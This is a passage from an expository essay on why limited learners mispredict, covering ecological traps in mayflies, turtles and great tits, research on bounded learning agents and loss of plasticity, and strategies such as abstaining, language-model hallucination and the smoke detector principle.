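The cloth was as dark as the plastic, the foil was also shiny, and the sheets were equally warm, so darkness, shine and temperature can't explain the difference. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that its reflected light was no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies were no longer attracted to it. When they netted mayflies over the plastic and released them over another sheet, the insects flew back to the plastic.

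Later studies of other mayflies found similar results. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020), smooth black plastic again attracted the most mayflies, while a matt black surface with the texture of a rose petal attracted almost none. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015) reports that mayflies laid their eggs on a bridge mainly under the lamps, where the polarised light was strongest.

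Kriska and colleagues go further and argue that a road can attract mayflies more strongly than the creek does. Their measurements make this plausible. Dry asphalt polarised about 31% of the light it reflected, fairly evenly along the road, whereas the creek's polarisation varied from ripple to ripple and was low wherever trees blocked the sky. But they didn't include water among the surfaces they tested, or compare the number of eggs on the road with the number in the creek. The experiment therefore shows which cue attracts mayflies to the road and that the eggs they lay there die, but not that they prefer asphalt to water.

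### Turtles that eat plastic

When turtles eat plastic, it is hard to tell whether they mistakenly prefer it or are just not choosy. In a 2021 review in *Science*, Robson Santos, Gabriel Machovsky-Capuska and Ryan Andrades treated plastic eating by wild animals as an evolutionary trap. They named three things that make it likely: how much plastic there is, how readily an animal accepts something as food, and how closely the plastic resembles its natural food.

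Plastic can smell like food to a sea turtle as well as look like it. In 2020, Joseph Pfaller and colleagues gave 15 young loggerheads several smells to investigate. Plastic that had spent weeks in the sea, where microbes and algae grow on it, drew much the same response as food, while clean plastic did not.

Plastic can make a turtle's sensible feeding rule harmful even if the turtle doesn't change. Suppose a turtle eats everything that looks like a jellyfish, and 5% of those objects are plastic bags. It eats 19 jellyfish for each bag, so the rule benefits the turtle unless a bag does more harm than 19 jellyfish do good. If half the objects are bags, the rule harms the turtle if a bag does more harm than one jellyfish does good. The turtle could be more selective, but it would then miss some real jellyfish.

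Chris Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2018, from Australian records of dead and stranded turtles, that a turtle with 14 pieces of plastic in its gut has a 50% chance of dying from them. Stranded turtles may not be typical of turtles at sea, though. Plastic in a turtle's gut also doesn't show that the turtle preferred it to food, because the turtle may have swallowed it along with seaweed.

### Great tits in two countries

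A great tit has to forecast when food will be plentiful, because she starts laying about a month before her chicks need the most food. She lays around nine eggs at one a day and sits on them for about twelve days, and the chicks' appetite peaks some ten days after they hatch. They eat mainly caterpillars, which are plentiful for only a few weeks. She times her laying partly by the temperature in early spring, since in the past a warm early spring usually meant early caterpillars.

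In 1998, Marcel Visser and colleagues reported that great tits in the Hoge Veluwe, a national park in the Netherlands, had not begun to lay any earlier over 23 years, although warmer springs were making caterpillars appear earlier. Early layers had a growing advantage over late ones. The researchers attributed the mismatch to temperatures changing differently in the weeks when the birds decide when to lay and in the later weeks when caterpillars grow.

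In 2008, Anne Charmantier and colleagues used 47 years of records to show that great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, had shifted their laying about two weeks earlier and had kept closely to the timing of the caterpillars. Individual females laid earlier in warmer years, and this flexibility was enough to explain the shift without genetic change.

Arild Husby and colleagues compared the two populations in 2010 and found that, on average, laying dates responded to temperature in a similar way in both, so the British birds are not necessarily better forecasters. The same rule can succeed in one wood and fail in another. In an invented example, every bird lays four days earlier for each degree of warming in early spring, and caterpillars peak four days earlier for each degree of warming in late spring. If both periods warm by two degrees, birds and caterpillars both move forward by eight days.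 If only late spring warms by two degrees, the caterpillars peak eight days earlier but the birds lay at the same time as before.

The two woods differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is the most informative of these cases because it includes a success. An observer who had studied only the Dutch birds might have blamed their brains for an error that depended largely on local weather.

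The Dutch case also shows that errors can harm individuals without reducing a population. In 2013, Thomas Reed and colleagues found that the population didn't grow more slowly after years when the birds timed their breeding badly. Fewer chicks fledged in those years, but they had less competition, and a larger share of them survived.

### How fast the error goes away

Selection can correct the response to a failed cue only if some animals already respond differently and pass the difference on. Suppose that in a population of a million, 100 animals avoid a trap, their offspring do too, and each leaves exactly one descendant per generation. If the trap reduces the number of offspring the other animals leave by a fifth, avoiders will make up half of the population after about 41 generations. If it reduces the number by nine tenths, this takes only four. In both cases, only about 200 animals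 are left by then. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trapped population can die out if it becomes too small before it adapts. Where survivors benefit from the loss of competitors, as the Dutch chicks did, the population can stay large while it adapts.

Australian black snakes seem to have escaped a trap in this way. People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the toads' poison kills many of the predators that attack them as they would a native frog. In 2006, Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to the poison, than snakes from areas without toads. They tried to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey and failed, so the difference was probably genetic and had evolved in fewer than 23 generations.

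It is less clear that the Dutch great tits have corrected their cue. In 2005, Daniel Nussey and colleagues found that females there differ in how strongly they respond to temperature, that part of this difference is heritable, and that selection increasingly favoured the more responsive birds, so a stronger response could evolve. The mismatch later shrank, but in 2021 Visser and colleagues attributed this to a slowdown in late-spring warming. Caterpillars had stopped appearing earlier each year, which gave the birds a chance to catch up. They expect the gap to widen again as the climate warms.

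Learning can be much faster if an animal survives its mistake. A northern quoll, a small marsupial predator, can't learn from eating a large toad because the toad kills it. In 2010, Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine gave young quolls a dead toad that was too small to kill them and was laced with a chemical that made them feel sick. These quolls were less likely to attack live toads and survived longer in the wild than untrained quolls.

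Other animals get too few chances to correct a mistake. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps allow only one response in a lifetime. The adult mayflies that swarm on a bridge in Pennsylvania live for 24 to 48 hours, and the females die as they lay their eggs, according to Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge*. A female that lays her eggs on the road can't choose again, and she can't spread her risk as some desert plants do, with seeds that sprout in different years.

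*Trapped by habitat choice* argues that traps are very stable when animals inherit a fixed preference for a habitat, but less so when they come to prefer the habitat they grew up in. In the second case, a few animals will end up in the better habitat by accident and their young will then choose it, whereas an inherited preference would need a rare mutation to change.

A population is also more likely to survive a trap that leaves good habitat intact. The model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* suggests that extinction is more likely when people degrade an existing habitat than when they add a new, deceptive one. By this reasoning, poisoning the only creek would endanger mayflies more than building a road beside it.

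### Was the animal too small or too late?

The mayflies' errors are systematic, since anyone who can measure polarisation can predict where they will land. They are also harmful, because the eggs die. Neither fact shows that mayflies lack the capacity to do better.

A mayfly might avoid the road with one more check, such as whether the surface is wet. Kriska and colleagues note that many other water insects land on a surface that looks right, find it unsuitable and leave, although the six mayfly species in their study didn't. An insect whose brain is no larger than a mayfly's may therefore avoid the mistake. The quolls are more direct evidence that an animal can do this without a larger brain, because their brains were the same size before and after the lesson.

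Limited capacity may still explain why animals depend on so few cues. As long as every strongly polarising surface near a creek was water, a mayfly would have learned nothing new by checking for wetness, and the check would have taken time and nerve cells. The best small model therefore leaves it out. An animal with unlimited capacity could have kept the check anyway and might have noticed that roads are dry. But its ancestors had never met a road either, so it could not have learned from their experience which cue to trust when the two disagreed. Limited capacity seems to make an animal more vulnerable to a change in its environment, but whether the cue it kept fails depends on the change.

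Published cases also give a poor idea of how often animals make these mistakes, because a beetle that lands on a bottle gets reported and one that flies past doesn't. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, avoided some of this bias by recording all the species present at 20 sites in western Mexico. At each site they set out four trays, two with strong polarisation and two with weak, and filled one of each pair with water. At every site, only some of the species present were attracted to the deceptive surfaces, and the researchers conclude that most species are not. Some species preferred the polarising trays, while others responded to water or colour.

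The researchers had also expected dragonflies in places with many cars to have lost their attraction to polarised light, which car paintwork reflects. They found few differences between dragonflies in a nature reserve with no cars and those in a town with 257. The insects might have had too little time to adapt, but it could equally be that the cars do them little harm. The study included only one locality at each level of exposure, and 130 of the 136 insects observed were males, so it provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

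Distinguishing a capacity limit from a lack of time to adapt would require keeping the changed environment stable and watching the animals over enough generations. If they err only because they have had too little time, their error rate should keep falling until it is close to zero. If they lack capacity, their error rate should level off at a higher value, as it does for a machine with too few states. But errors can also level off because no animal in the population has a useful mutation, or because none can sense the difference between the trap and the real thing.

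An experiment with fruit flies could rule out these alternatives. Flies can learn that one smell comes with sugar and another with a shock. Researchers could first check that flies can learn each of, say, ten such pairs separately, which would show that their senses are good enough. They could then test flies on all ten at once and breed from the best performers for many generations. If the flies eventually mastered all ten with no more memory cells than before, their ancestors had only needed time to evolve. If each newly learned pair kept replacing an old one, and flies with more memory cells could remember more pairs, the limit would be memory capacity. Field studies of traps rarely include such a comparison. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* observes that researchers have put more effort into documenting traps than into understanding the senses and thought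 processes behind them.

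## Artificial learners in simulated worlds larger than themselves

Researchers can give a simulated learner more memory by changing one number in a program, then see whether it stops making a mistake. Biologists can rarely do this with an animal. Because the researchers also wrote the rules of the simulated world, they can work out how accurate the best possible forecast would be.

Much of this work builds on the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out under that name in 2024. They argue that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't learn the best solution and must use an approximate one. In their view, faster computers won't close the gap, partly because the world contains those computers too.

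### A stable world that seems to change

An agent with an approximate model can settle on the best one it finds or keep revising it as new observations arrive. Researchers call the second approach tracking. Tracking helps if the world changes, but in 2007, Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver showed that it can also beat every fixed solution in a world whose rules stay the same.

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which electricity prices follow a different fixed pattern in each of two seasons. A program with enough capacity learns both patterns and then has nothing more to learn, but a program that can hold only one must relearn each pattern when its season returns.

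To put numbers on this, suppose the price averages 40 in summer and 80 in winter, each season lasts 180 days, and daily prices scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The program stores a single number, which is its forecast for the next day. The best fixed forecast is 60, which is always 20 away from the current average. A tracking program instead moves its number part of the way towards each new price. The table shows its average squared error, minus that of a forecaster who knows the season and both averages:

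| How far the forecast moves towards each new price | Extra error from changes of season | Extra error from daily scatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (always 60) | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 5% of the way | 91 | 3 | 94 |
| 30% of the way | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| All the way | 9 | 100 | 109 |

A slow tracker takes weeks to adjust to a new season, while a fast one adjusts to every random fluctuation. A step size of 30% is close to the best compromise. It removes more than 90% of the extra error, but no step size removes all of it. Part of the remaining error is systematic, with forecasts too low at the start of every winter and too high at the start of every summer.

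In most machine learning problems, a learner's shortfall compared with someone who knew the answer from the start shrinks to nothing as data accumulates. But Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue that some shortfall usually persists for an agent with limited computation in a complex world.

They therefore judge an agent by its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on how much it can compute at each step. By this standard, forgetting something that will never matter again does no harm. Forgetting something that will matter does little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly, like a software engineer who brushes up on a programming language for a year-long project. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that two agents get the same score even if they are identical except that one performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps.

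### Forgetting and failing to absorb

Kumar and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the two parts of excess error, forgetting and implasticity. At each step, the agent loses

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(U_t;\,X_{t+2},X_{t+3},\dots\mid U_{t+1},X_{t+1})}_{\text{forgetting}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(X_t;\,X_{t+1},X_{t+2},\dots\mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

and the long-run average of this sum is the excess error. The forgetting term is the information about the future that was in the old agent state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The implasticity term is the information about the future that was in an observation and didn't make it into the agent state.

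In the imaginary town, the gadget without memory never stores the day's weather, so it has nothing to forget, and its whole excess error of 0.28 bits a day is implasticity.

In a second imaginary town, each day has an 80% chance of matching the weather two days earlier, and the previous day's weather is irrelevant. A gadget with one bit of memory that always stores the latest day records each day's weather in full, but overwrites it just before it becomes useful. The gadget again loses 0.28 bits a day, all through forgetting.

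Another gadget has the same single bit for the weather and a clock that distinguishes odd days from even ones. It stores the weather only on even days, so it can give the right probabilities for every even day but has to guess 50% for every odd day. With so little memory, the gadget halves its error by ignoring the weather on odd days, and loses 0.14 bits a day on average. All of this loss is implasticity.

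### Worlds in which more capacity always helps

Both towns are small worlds because a few bits of memory are enough to eliminate the excess error. Kumar and colleagues (2024) wanted simulated worlds in which this never happens, and set two requirements.

The first concerns how the smallest possible excess error falls as capacity grows. They call a world *k*-complex if an agent with capacity *c* can at best achieve an error proportional to

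$$\frac{1}{c^{\,k}}$$

Halving the error takes twice the capacity if *k* is 1 and four times the capacity if *k* is 1/2. In either case, the error never reaches zero. The idea comes from large language models, whose error on new text falls roughly as a power of the computation that goes into them. In the usual test problems for continual learning, by contrast, an agent above a certain size gains almost nothing from growing.

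They also require that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning, meaning that its state keeps taking in information from new observations. A world can be too big for an agent without meeting this requirement. For example, the shop assistant can remember only ten of her hundred regular customers. If all hundred are equally likely to come in, she gains nothing by replacing one of the ten with someone new, so she may as well keep the same ten forever.

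"Learning" has a very broad meaning here. The gadget that stores today's weather never stops learning in this sense, because it takes in new information every day, although it always follows the same simple rule and its forecasts are already as good as possible. An agent stops learning only if it freezes its entire memory, which would leave the gadget stuck with one day's weather. The requirement therefore means that an agent must keep its memory up to date, which it can do without changing its view of how the world works.

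### The Rule 110 experiment

To meet both requirements, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. Its cells lie in a row, and each is on or off. A cell will be off at the next step if it and its right-hand neighbour are both off now, or if it and both its neighbours are on. Otherwise it will be on. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that on an infinite row this rule can carry out any computation a computer can.

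The simulated version had 32 cells joined in a ring. The agent was a neural network that saw 16 of them and had to forecast those 16 cells 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead. The program first set the cells to the number 1 in binary, then reset them to the next whole number after every 100 steps.

Forecasting further ahead is harder because the influence of the hidden cells spreads into the visible ones from both ends, by one cell per step. One step ahead, the visible cells determine 14 of the 16 answers. Four steps ahead, they determine only eight, and from eight steps on, every answer may depend on a hidden cell.

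At the longer distances, doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its errors, whether the researchers made it deeper or wider. We would expect this in a world with a *k* of about 1. The longer forecasts also required more continual adjustment, and some networks gradually became worse at adjusting. These networks kept up only when the training method pulled their internal settings back towards their starting values.

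However, this world is large only relative to the networks in the experiment. Its state fits into 32 bits, so a short program that contained the rule and tracked every cell would never make a mistake. Because the starting numbers follow a fixed order, a program for the first 1,000 runs would need only 17 bits to record the current run and step, and it could calculate everything else. The error therefore can't keep halving indefinitely as capacity grows, and the experiment supports the power law only for the range of sizes tested. Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment as an illustration and accept that an agent with unlimited capacity could encode the whole history.

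The experiment also measures capacity differently from the theory, which defines it as the amount of information about the past in the agent state. The experiment uses the size of a network that sees only the current 16 cells. The network has no record of the last few steps, so it can't use them to work out what the hidden cells contain. A larger network can calculate more with what it sees, so the result may reflect limited computation more than limited memory. The researchers expect a clearer relationship for an agent that remembers its history, but they didn't test such an agent.

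### An agent made from the cells of its world

Lewandowski and colleagues avoid the finite ring by studying infinite worlds theoretically, such as the Game of Life, which are always larger than an agent made from their cells.

Their agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Some of its cells hold its input, some its internal state and some its output. The rule that governs all cells in the world also updates the agent. They prove that such an agent is in the same position as an ordinary learning program that sees only part of an infinitely large environment.

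If its input stays constant, a machine with *m* states soon falls into a loop, so it can't produce a pattern that takes longer than *m* steps to repeat. Adding states raises this limit but never removes it. An agent made of cells also can't be arbitrarily small, and the world may need many steps to carry out one of the agent's steps. The agent therefore generally perceives its surroundings in less detail than they contain and more slowly than they change.

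An agent that can't produce some behaviour may never need it, though. To show that an embedded agent has to keep learning, Lewandowski and colleagues need to give it a goal, and they propose a new one that they call interactivity. An agent's behaviour here means the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

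where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity. In the second term, the shortest program that prints the future behaviour can also read the past behaviour.

An agent's interactivity is high only if its future behaviour is complex and its past makes that behaviour predictable. An agent that always does the same thing has almost no interactivity, because a very short program can print its future. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has almost none, because its past doesn't help to shorten the description of its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity. They also argue that an agent that stops learning falls short of the maximum.

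Suppose, however, that a music box repeats a random sequence of 1,000 high and low notes. A program that prints the next 1,000 notes takes about 1,000 bits, but only a few bits if it can copy them from the last round. The music box therefore has an interactivity of almost 1,000 bits, nearly as much as its capacity allows, although it learns nothing. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it treats an agent as having stopped learning only when its internal state stops changing, and the music box's state changes as long as its cylinder turns.

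### Measuring interactivity in practice

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in their simulations Lewandowski and colleagues used prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy of this predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. To score well, the agent has to behave in ways that its predictor can't yet forecast but can quickly learn to forecast.

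A music box would eventually score zero on this measure, because its predictor would either learn the tune or reach the limit of what it can learn. The agent has to keep learning to keep its score above zero, but this follows largely from how the score is defined. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to its frozen copy and the score is zero. If the agent stops changing how it acts, its predictor can settle on a fixed forecast, and the score again falls to zero.

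An agent that doesn't aim to keep adapting may have no reason to keep learning. A machine with three states predicts the sequence 0, 0, 1 perfectly without revising its rule. An agent whose only goal was accurate forecasting would do well to avoid the unfamiliar experiences that interactivity rewards. The theorem is therefore about agents whose goal is to keep adapting, and doesn't show that a limited forecaster must do so to forecast well. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis.

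The researchers tested the idea with an agent that had no surroundings. At each step, its action was to produce a list of 1,000 numbers, and it observed only that list. A linear predictor tried to forecast future lists. The researchers compared two kinds of network for choosing the actions. One was a deep network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The other was a deep linear network, which has the same layers without this step.

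The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could forecast the wave for a short time, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it for long. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score a lot, while widening them raised it only slightly.

This effect of depth is surprising because a stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't. The gain must come from how a deeper network changes during training. Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest this, writing that greater capacity lets the network change more quickly. The contrast between the two networks is harder to interpret, because both had to produce behaviour that a linear predictor could learn, which may have favoured the linear network. The experiment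 also involved no outside world, so it doesn't show which network would better predict one.

### Does a bounded agent ever settle?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that limited agents can converge, which seems to conflict with the view that such an agent should never stop learning in a big world. They describe a bounded agent as a finite set of states with one fixed rule for choosing actions and another for moving between states. When the agent learns something, even a new way of acting, it moves to a different state.

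Abel and colleagues then ask how many states it takes to reproduce the agent's behaviour from a given time onwards. This number can fall over time but never rise. For example, a gambler might try several slot machines and then play the same one forever. From then on, one state is enough to reproduce the gambler's behaviour. Since the number can't fall below one, it must eventually stop falling, and they say that the agent's behaviour has then converged. By this definition, every bounded agent converges in every environment.

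The electricity program also converges if it stores its forecast to a fixed number of decimal places. The forecast changes every day, but it always moves among the same finite set of values by the same rule. One can say the program "keeps learning" by looking at the stored number, or "has converged" by looking at the rule that updates it, so the disagreement is mostly about words.

Abel and colleagues also define convergence for performance. They compare how well an agent performs after different visits to the same agent state, and call the largest difference the agent's distortion. Distortion never rises either, so it also approaches a limit, which may be above zero.

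In the world that repeats 0, 0, 1, the two-state machine that guesses 1 after every 0 makes this guess twice in each pass, and is wrong the first time and right the second. If performance means the success of the next guess, the distortion never goes away, because the machine is in the same state both times. If performance means the average over an unlimited future, the distortion is zero, because the machine gets two thirds of its guesses right wherever it starts. An agent can therefore converge completely by the second measure and still make the same mistake forever.

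Abel and colleagues prove that permanent distortion can arise even where the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. An agent that always stores its latest observation has no distortion in such an environment, but a program that uses Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how good each action is, may have permanent distortion if its capacity is too small.

### When old knowledge gets in the way

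A tracking agent also has to decide how much weight to give what it learned long ago. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) compare two extreme strategies for a program that faces one task after another. A retaining program always trains on a mixture of data from every task so far. A fresh-start program resets at the beginning of each task and trains only on data from that task. Both make the same number of updates and use the same amount of data per update.

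The program that retains old knowledge does better at first if the new task resembles the old ones. But if the tasks conflict, it settles on a compromise that suits none of them perfectly, while the program that starts afresh does badly at first and then reaches a better final level. Suppose starting afresh adds 300 points of error in total, and the compromise adds 2 points per step. Retaining old knowledge then produces less total error on tasks shorter than 150 steps and more on longer ones. Lanzillota and colleagues call this threshold the critical task duration, and derive it for simple models and for neural networks that meet mild conditions. They report the same effects in tests with image classification and reinforcement learning.

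In the electricity example, the retaining program's fixed forecast of 60 is a compromise, and it is poor only because the program has to use one number for both seasons. A larger program that stored both averages and knew the season could retain everything without conflict. So old knowledge can do harm when an agent lacks either the capacity to keep it separate from new knowledge or the information about which of the two applies.

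Lanzillota and colleagues point out that training on all past data amounts to assuming that future tasks will be like past ones, which is reasonable for an agent exploring a large but stable world. When the world changes irreversibly, old data becomes less and less relevant. A program they trained on a window of recent tasks did better than both extremes when the tasks drifted in a controlled way. Their analysis usually assumes that the programs are told when one task ends and the next begins, which helps them. It also doesn't count the memory that the retaining program needs to store old data.

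### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent can track the world only if it remains able to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability, a problem called loss of plasticity. In one experiment, they trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which required it to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object. Its accuracy on new photographs fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network's.

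This decline comes from how training changes the network, not from a lack of capacity. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, and a newly initialised network of the same size could have learned any of them as well as the original network learned its first. Loss of plasticity is therefore narrower than the implasticity in the formula for excess error, which covers every failure to take in useful information, including failures caused by a full memory.

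Companies often avoid the problem by regularly training a new model from scratch. Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe an electricity price forecaster that its operators replace each month with a new one trained on the previous twelve months. This works, but it throws away all the computation used to train the earlier models. Dohare and colleagues found a remedy that needs less computation. Their method continually resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, and networks trained this way kept their ability to learn.

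Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that several separate mechanisms contribute to the loss of plasticity, so fixing any one of them isn't always enough. They found that combining two standard techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, was highly effective. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and weight decay keeps the network's weights small. Lewandowski and others found in 2025 that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, and designed a nonlinear network that shares some of their advantages. The finding about linear networks fits the result of the interactivity experiment, where the linear network kept adapting and the ReLU network didn't.

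Size still makes some difference. Kumar and colleagues (2023) cite experiments in which larger networks forgot less and stayed more plastic. But since a network can avoid most of this loss without growing, we can't count the resulting errors as ones a limited agent must make.

### How much tracking can achieve

An agent that never loses its ability to learn still has only finitely many states, so any lower bound on the error of machines of its size also applies to it. Tracking can reduce the agent's error toward that bound but not below it.

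In some worlds, this removes the excess error entirely, as with the town gadget that stores each new day's weather. The electricity program removes most of its excess error but not all, because one can't tell for certain from a single price which season has begun.

Tracking is also a mistake in some worlds. In Hellman and Cover's problem of telling two coins apart, an agent that uses only the last three tosses is wrong far more often than the best agent with the same number of states. The coin never changes, so a recent toss is no more informative than an old one, and an agent that keeps replacing old evidence with new loses what it has learned.

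Tracking is therefore useful when the recent past predicts the near future better than the distant past does. This seems to be true of most environments that animals and programs face, including many whose underlying rules never change. In a *k*-complex world, however, the error stays above zero for every finite agent, and an agent that tracks as well as possible can reduce it further only by gaining capacity. The electricity program, by contrast, could stop tracking if it had room for a second average and a calendar to identify the season, because it could then learn both averages as precisely as it can store them.

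## Strategies that limit the damage of misprediction

Tracking, combining experts, and publishing a fixed-point forecast all make an agent's forecasts more accurate. An agent can also keep the same forecasts but use them differently. For example, it can refuse to act on the doubtful ones, or act in a way that makes the worst mistakes rare. Some agents can also change their surroundings so that they have less to predict.

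### Declining to answer

Suppose a program checks 1,000 X-rays for broken bones. It has a 98% chance of being right on 800 of them and a 70% chance on the other 200, and it can tell the two groups apart. If it answers every time, it will make about 76 errors. If it passes the 200 hard cases to a radiologist, it will make about 16. Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when machines that read printed characters should pass on a case. If passing on a case is a tenth as bad as an error, for instance, the program should answer whenever its answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

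Abstaining only helps an agent that can tell its hard cases from its easy ones. In the imaginary town, the gadget with one bit of memory is 80% sure of every forecast, so it has no doubtful days to skip. The Bayesian agent that watched a fair coin is worse off. Its only hypotheses were that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. It is nearly always close to certain of one of them, though both are false, so it would rarely decline to say which is true.

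Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which sometimes state plausible falsehoods. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose a fifth of the statements about birthdays in that text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. An estimate due to Alan Turing then implies that about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text well will state unfamiliar birthdays about that often, but it can only guess the dates, and 364 out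 of 365 guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof assumes a weak form of calibration, which this stage of training tends to produce. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the result, in which a calibrated model's rate of falsehoods roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training text. The paper also adds new lower bounds.

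The birthday example shows errors from too little data, and Kalai and colleagues also give an example of errors from too little capacity. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. When it reaches the end of "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of". Its predictions are therefore the same for both sentences, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time across the two.

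Either model could avoid stating a falsehood by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is far more limited than any language model, yet it never states a falsehood. The proof doesn't apply to it because it isn't built to imitate the text, which it would forecast with an enormous excess error. So the falsehoods are inevitable only for a model that has to imitate its training text.

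Later training could teach a model to decline, but most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give partial credit. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and 70 on average if it guesses. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering then gains points on average exactly when *p* is above *t*:

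$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points for 90%. At the 75% threshold, the model that guesses scores −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

Better grading may not be enough, because a model can decline to answer at the right moments only if its probabilities are accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

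Organisms have a more basic difficulty, because doing nothing also has consequences. A gazelle that can't decide whether a rustle is a lion stays where it is, just as it would if it were sure there was no lion. A female mayfly that doesn't choose between the creek and the road will die within a day or two without laying her eggs. Abstaining protects an agent only if it has a safe default, such as handing the case to a radiologist or closing its shell. Even then the default has drawbacks. A patient who needs a dose in an emergency gets no help from "I don't know", and a mussel can't feed with its shell shut.

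### Choosing the cheaper error

The gazelle has to risk one of two errors. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Fleeing costs *F* if there is no danger, which is (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Staying costs *M* if there is danger, or *pM* on average. Fleeing is therefore the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which we can rearrange as

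$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, a gazelle should flee whenever the probability of danger is above 1/101, or just under 1%. At a probability of 5%, fleeing does 0.95 units of harm on average and staying does 5, so the gazelle should flee every time, even though 19 out of 20 such escapes will be unnecessary.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety this way. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is a nuisance, but one that never did might also miss a fire. In his example, an animal uses 100 calories to flee from a lion and loses 10,000 if attacked, so fleeing is worthwhile when the chance of a lion is above 1%. He divides the first number by the second because an animal that flees uses 100 calories even when there is a lion. An animal that fails to flee from a lion therefore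 loses only 9,900 calories more than one that escapes. Putting 100 and 9,900 into the formula above gives the same 1%.

Nesse adds that 99% of the responses will be false alarms, but this is true only if every noise that makes an animal flee is exactly at the threshold. If half of those noises have a 1% chance of being a lion and the other half have a 50% chance, about three quarters of the animal's escapes are unnecessary.

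An animal with better senses can have fewer false alarms without taking more risk. Suppose the loudness of a rustle varies by the same amount whether a lion or the wind causes it. If lions are louder by two standard deviations on average, an animal that misses only 1% of lions has to flee from 63% of gusts. If lions are louder by four standard deviations, it has to flee from only 5%.

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to what people believe. Haselton and Nettle argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) that if one kind of error was more harmful than the other throughout evolution, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind. For example, people tend to expect an approaching object to reach them sooner than it does, which leaves a margin of safety. Johnson and colleagues (2013) give the example that people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake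 but rarely the reverse.

McKay and Efferson object that "bias" can refer either to behaviour or to belief. Someone who correctly thinks there is a 2% chance of a snake and steps back is following the ordinary theory of rational choice. Error management theory adds the claim that people do better with a distorted belief. This can be true only if something prevents them from holding the correct belief and acting cautiously on it.

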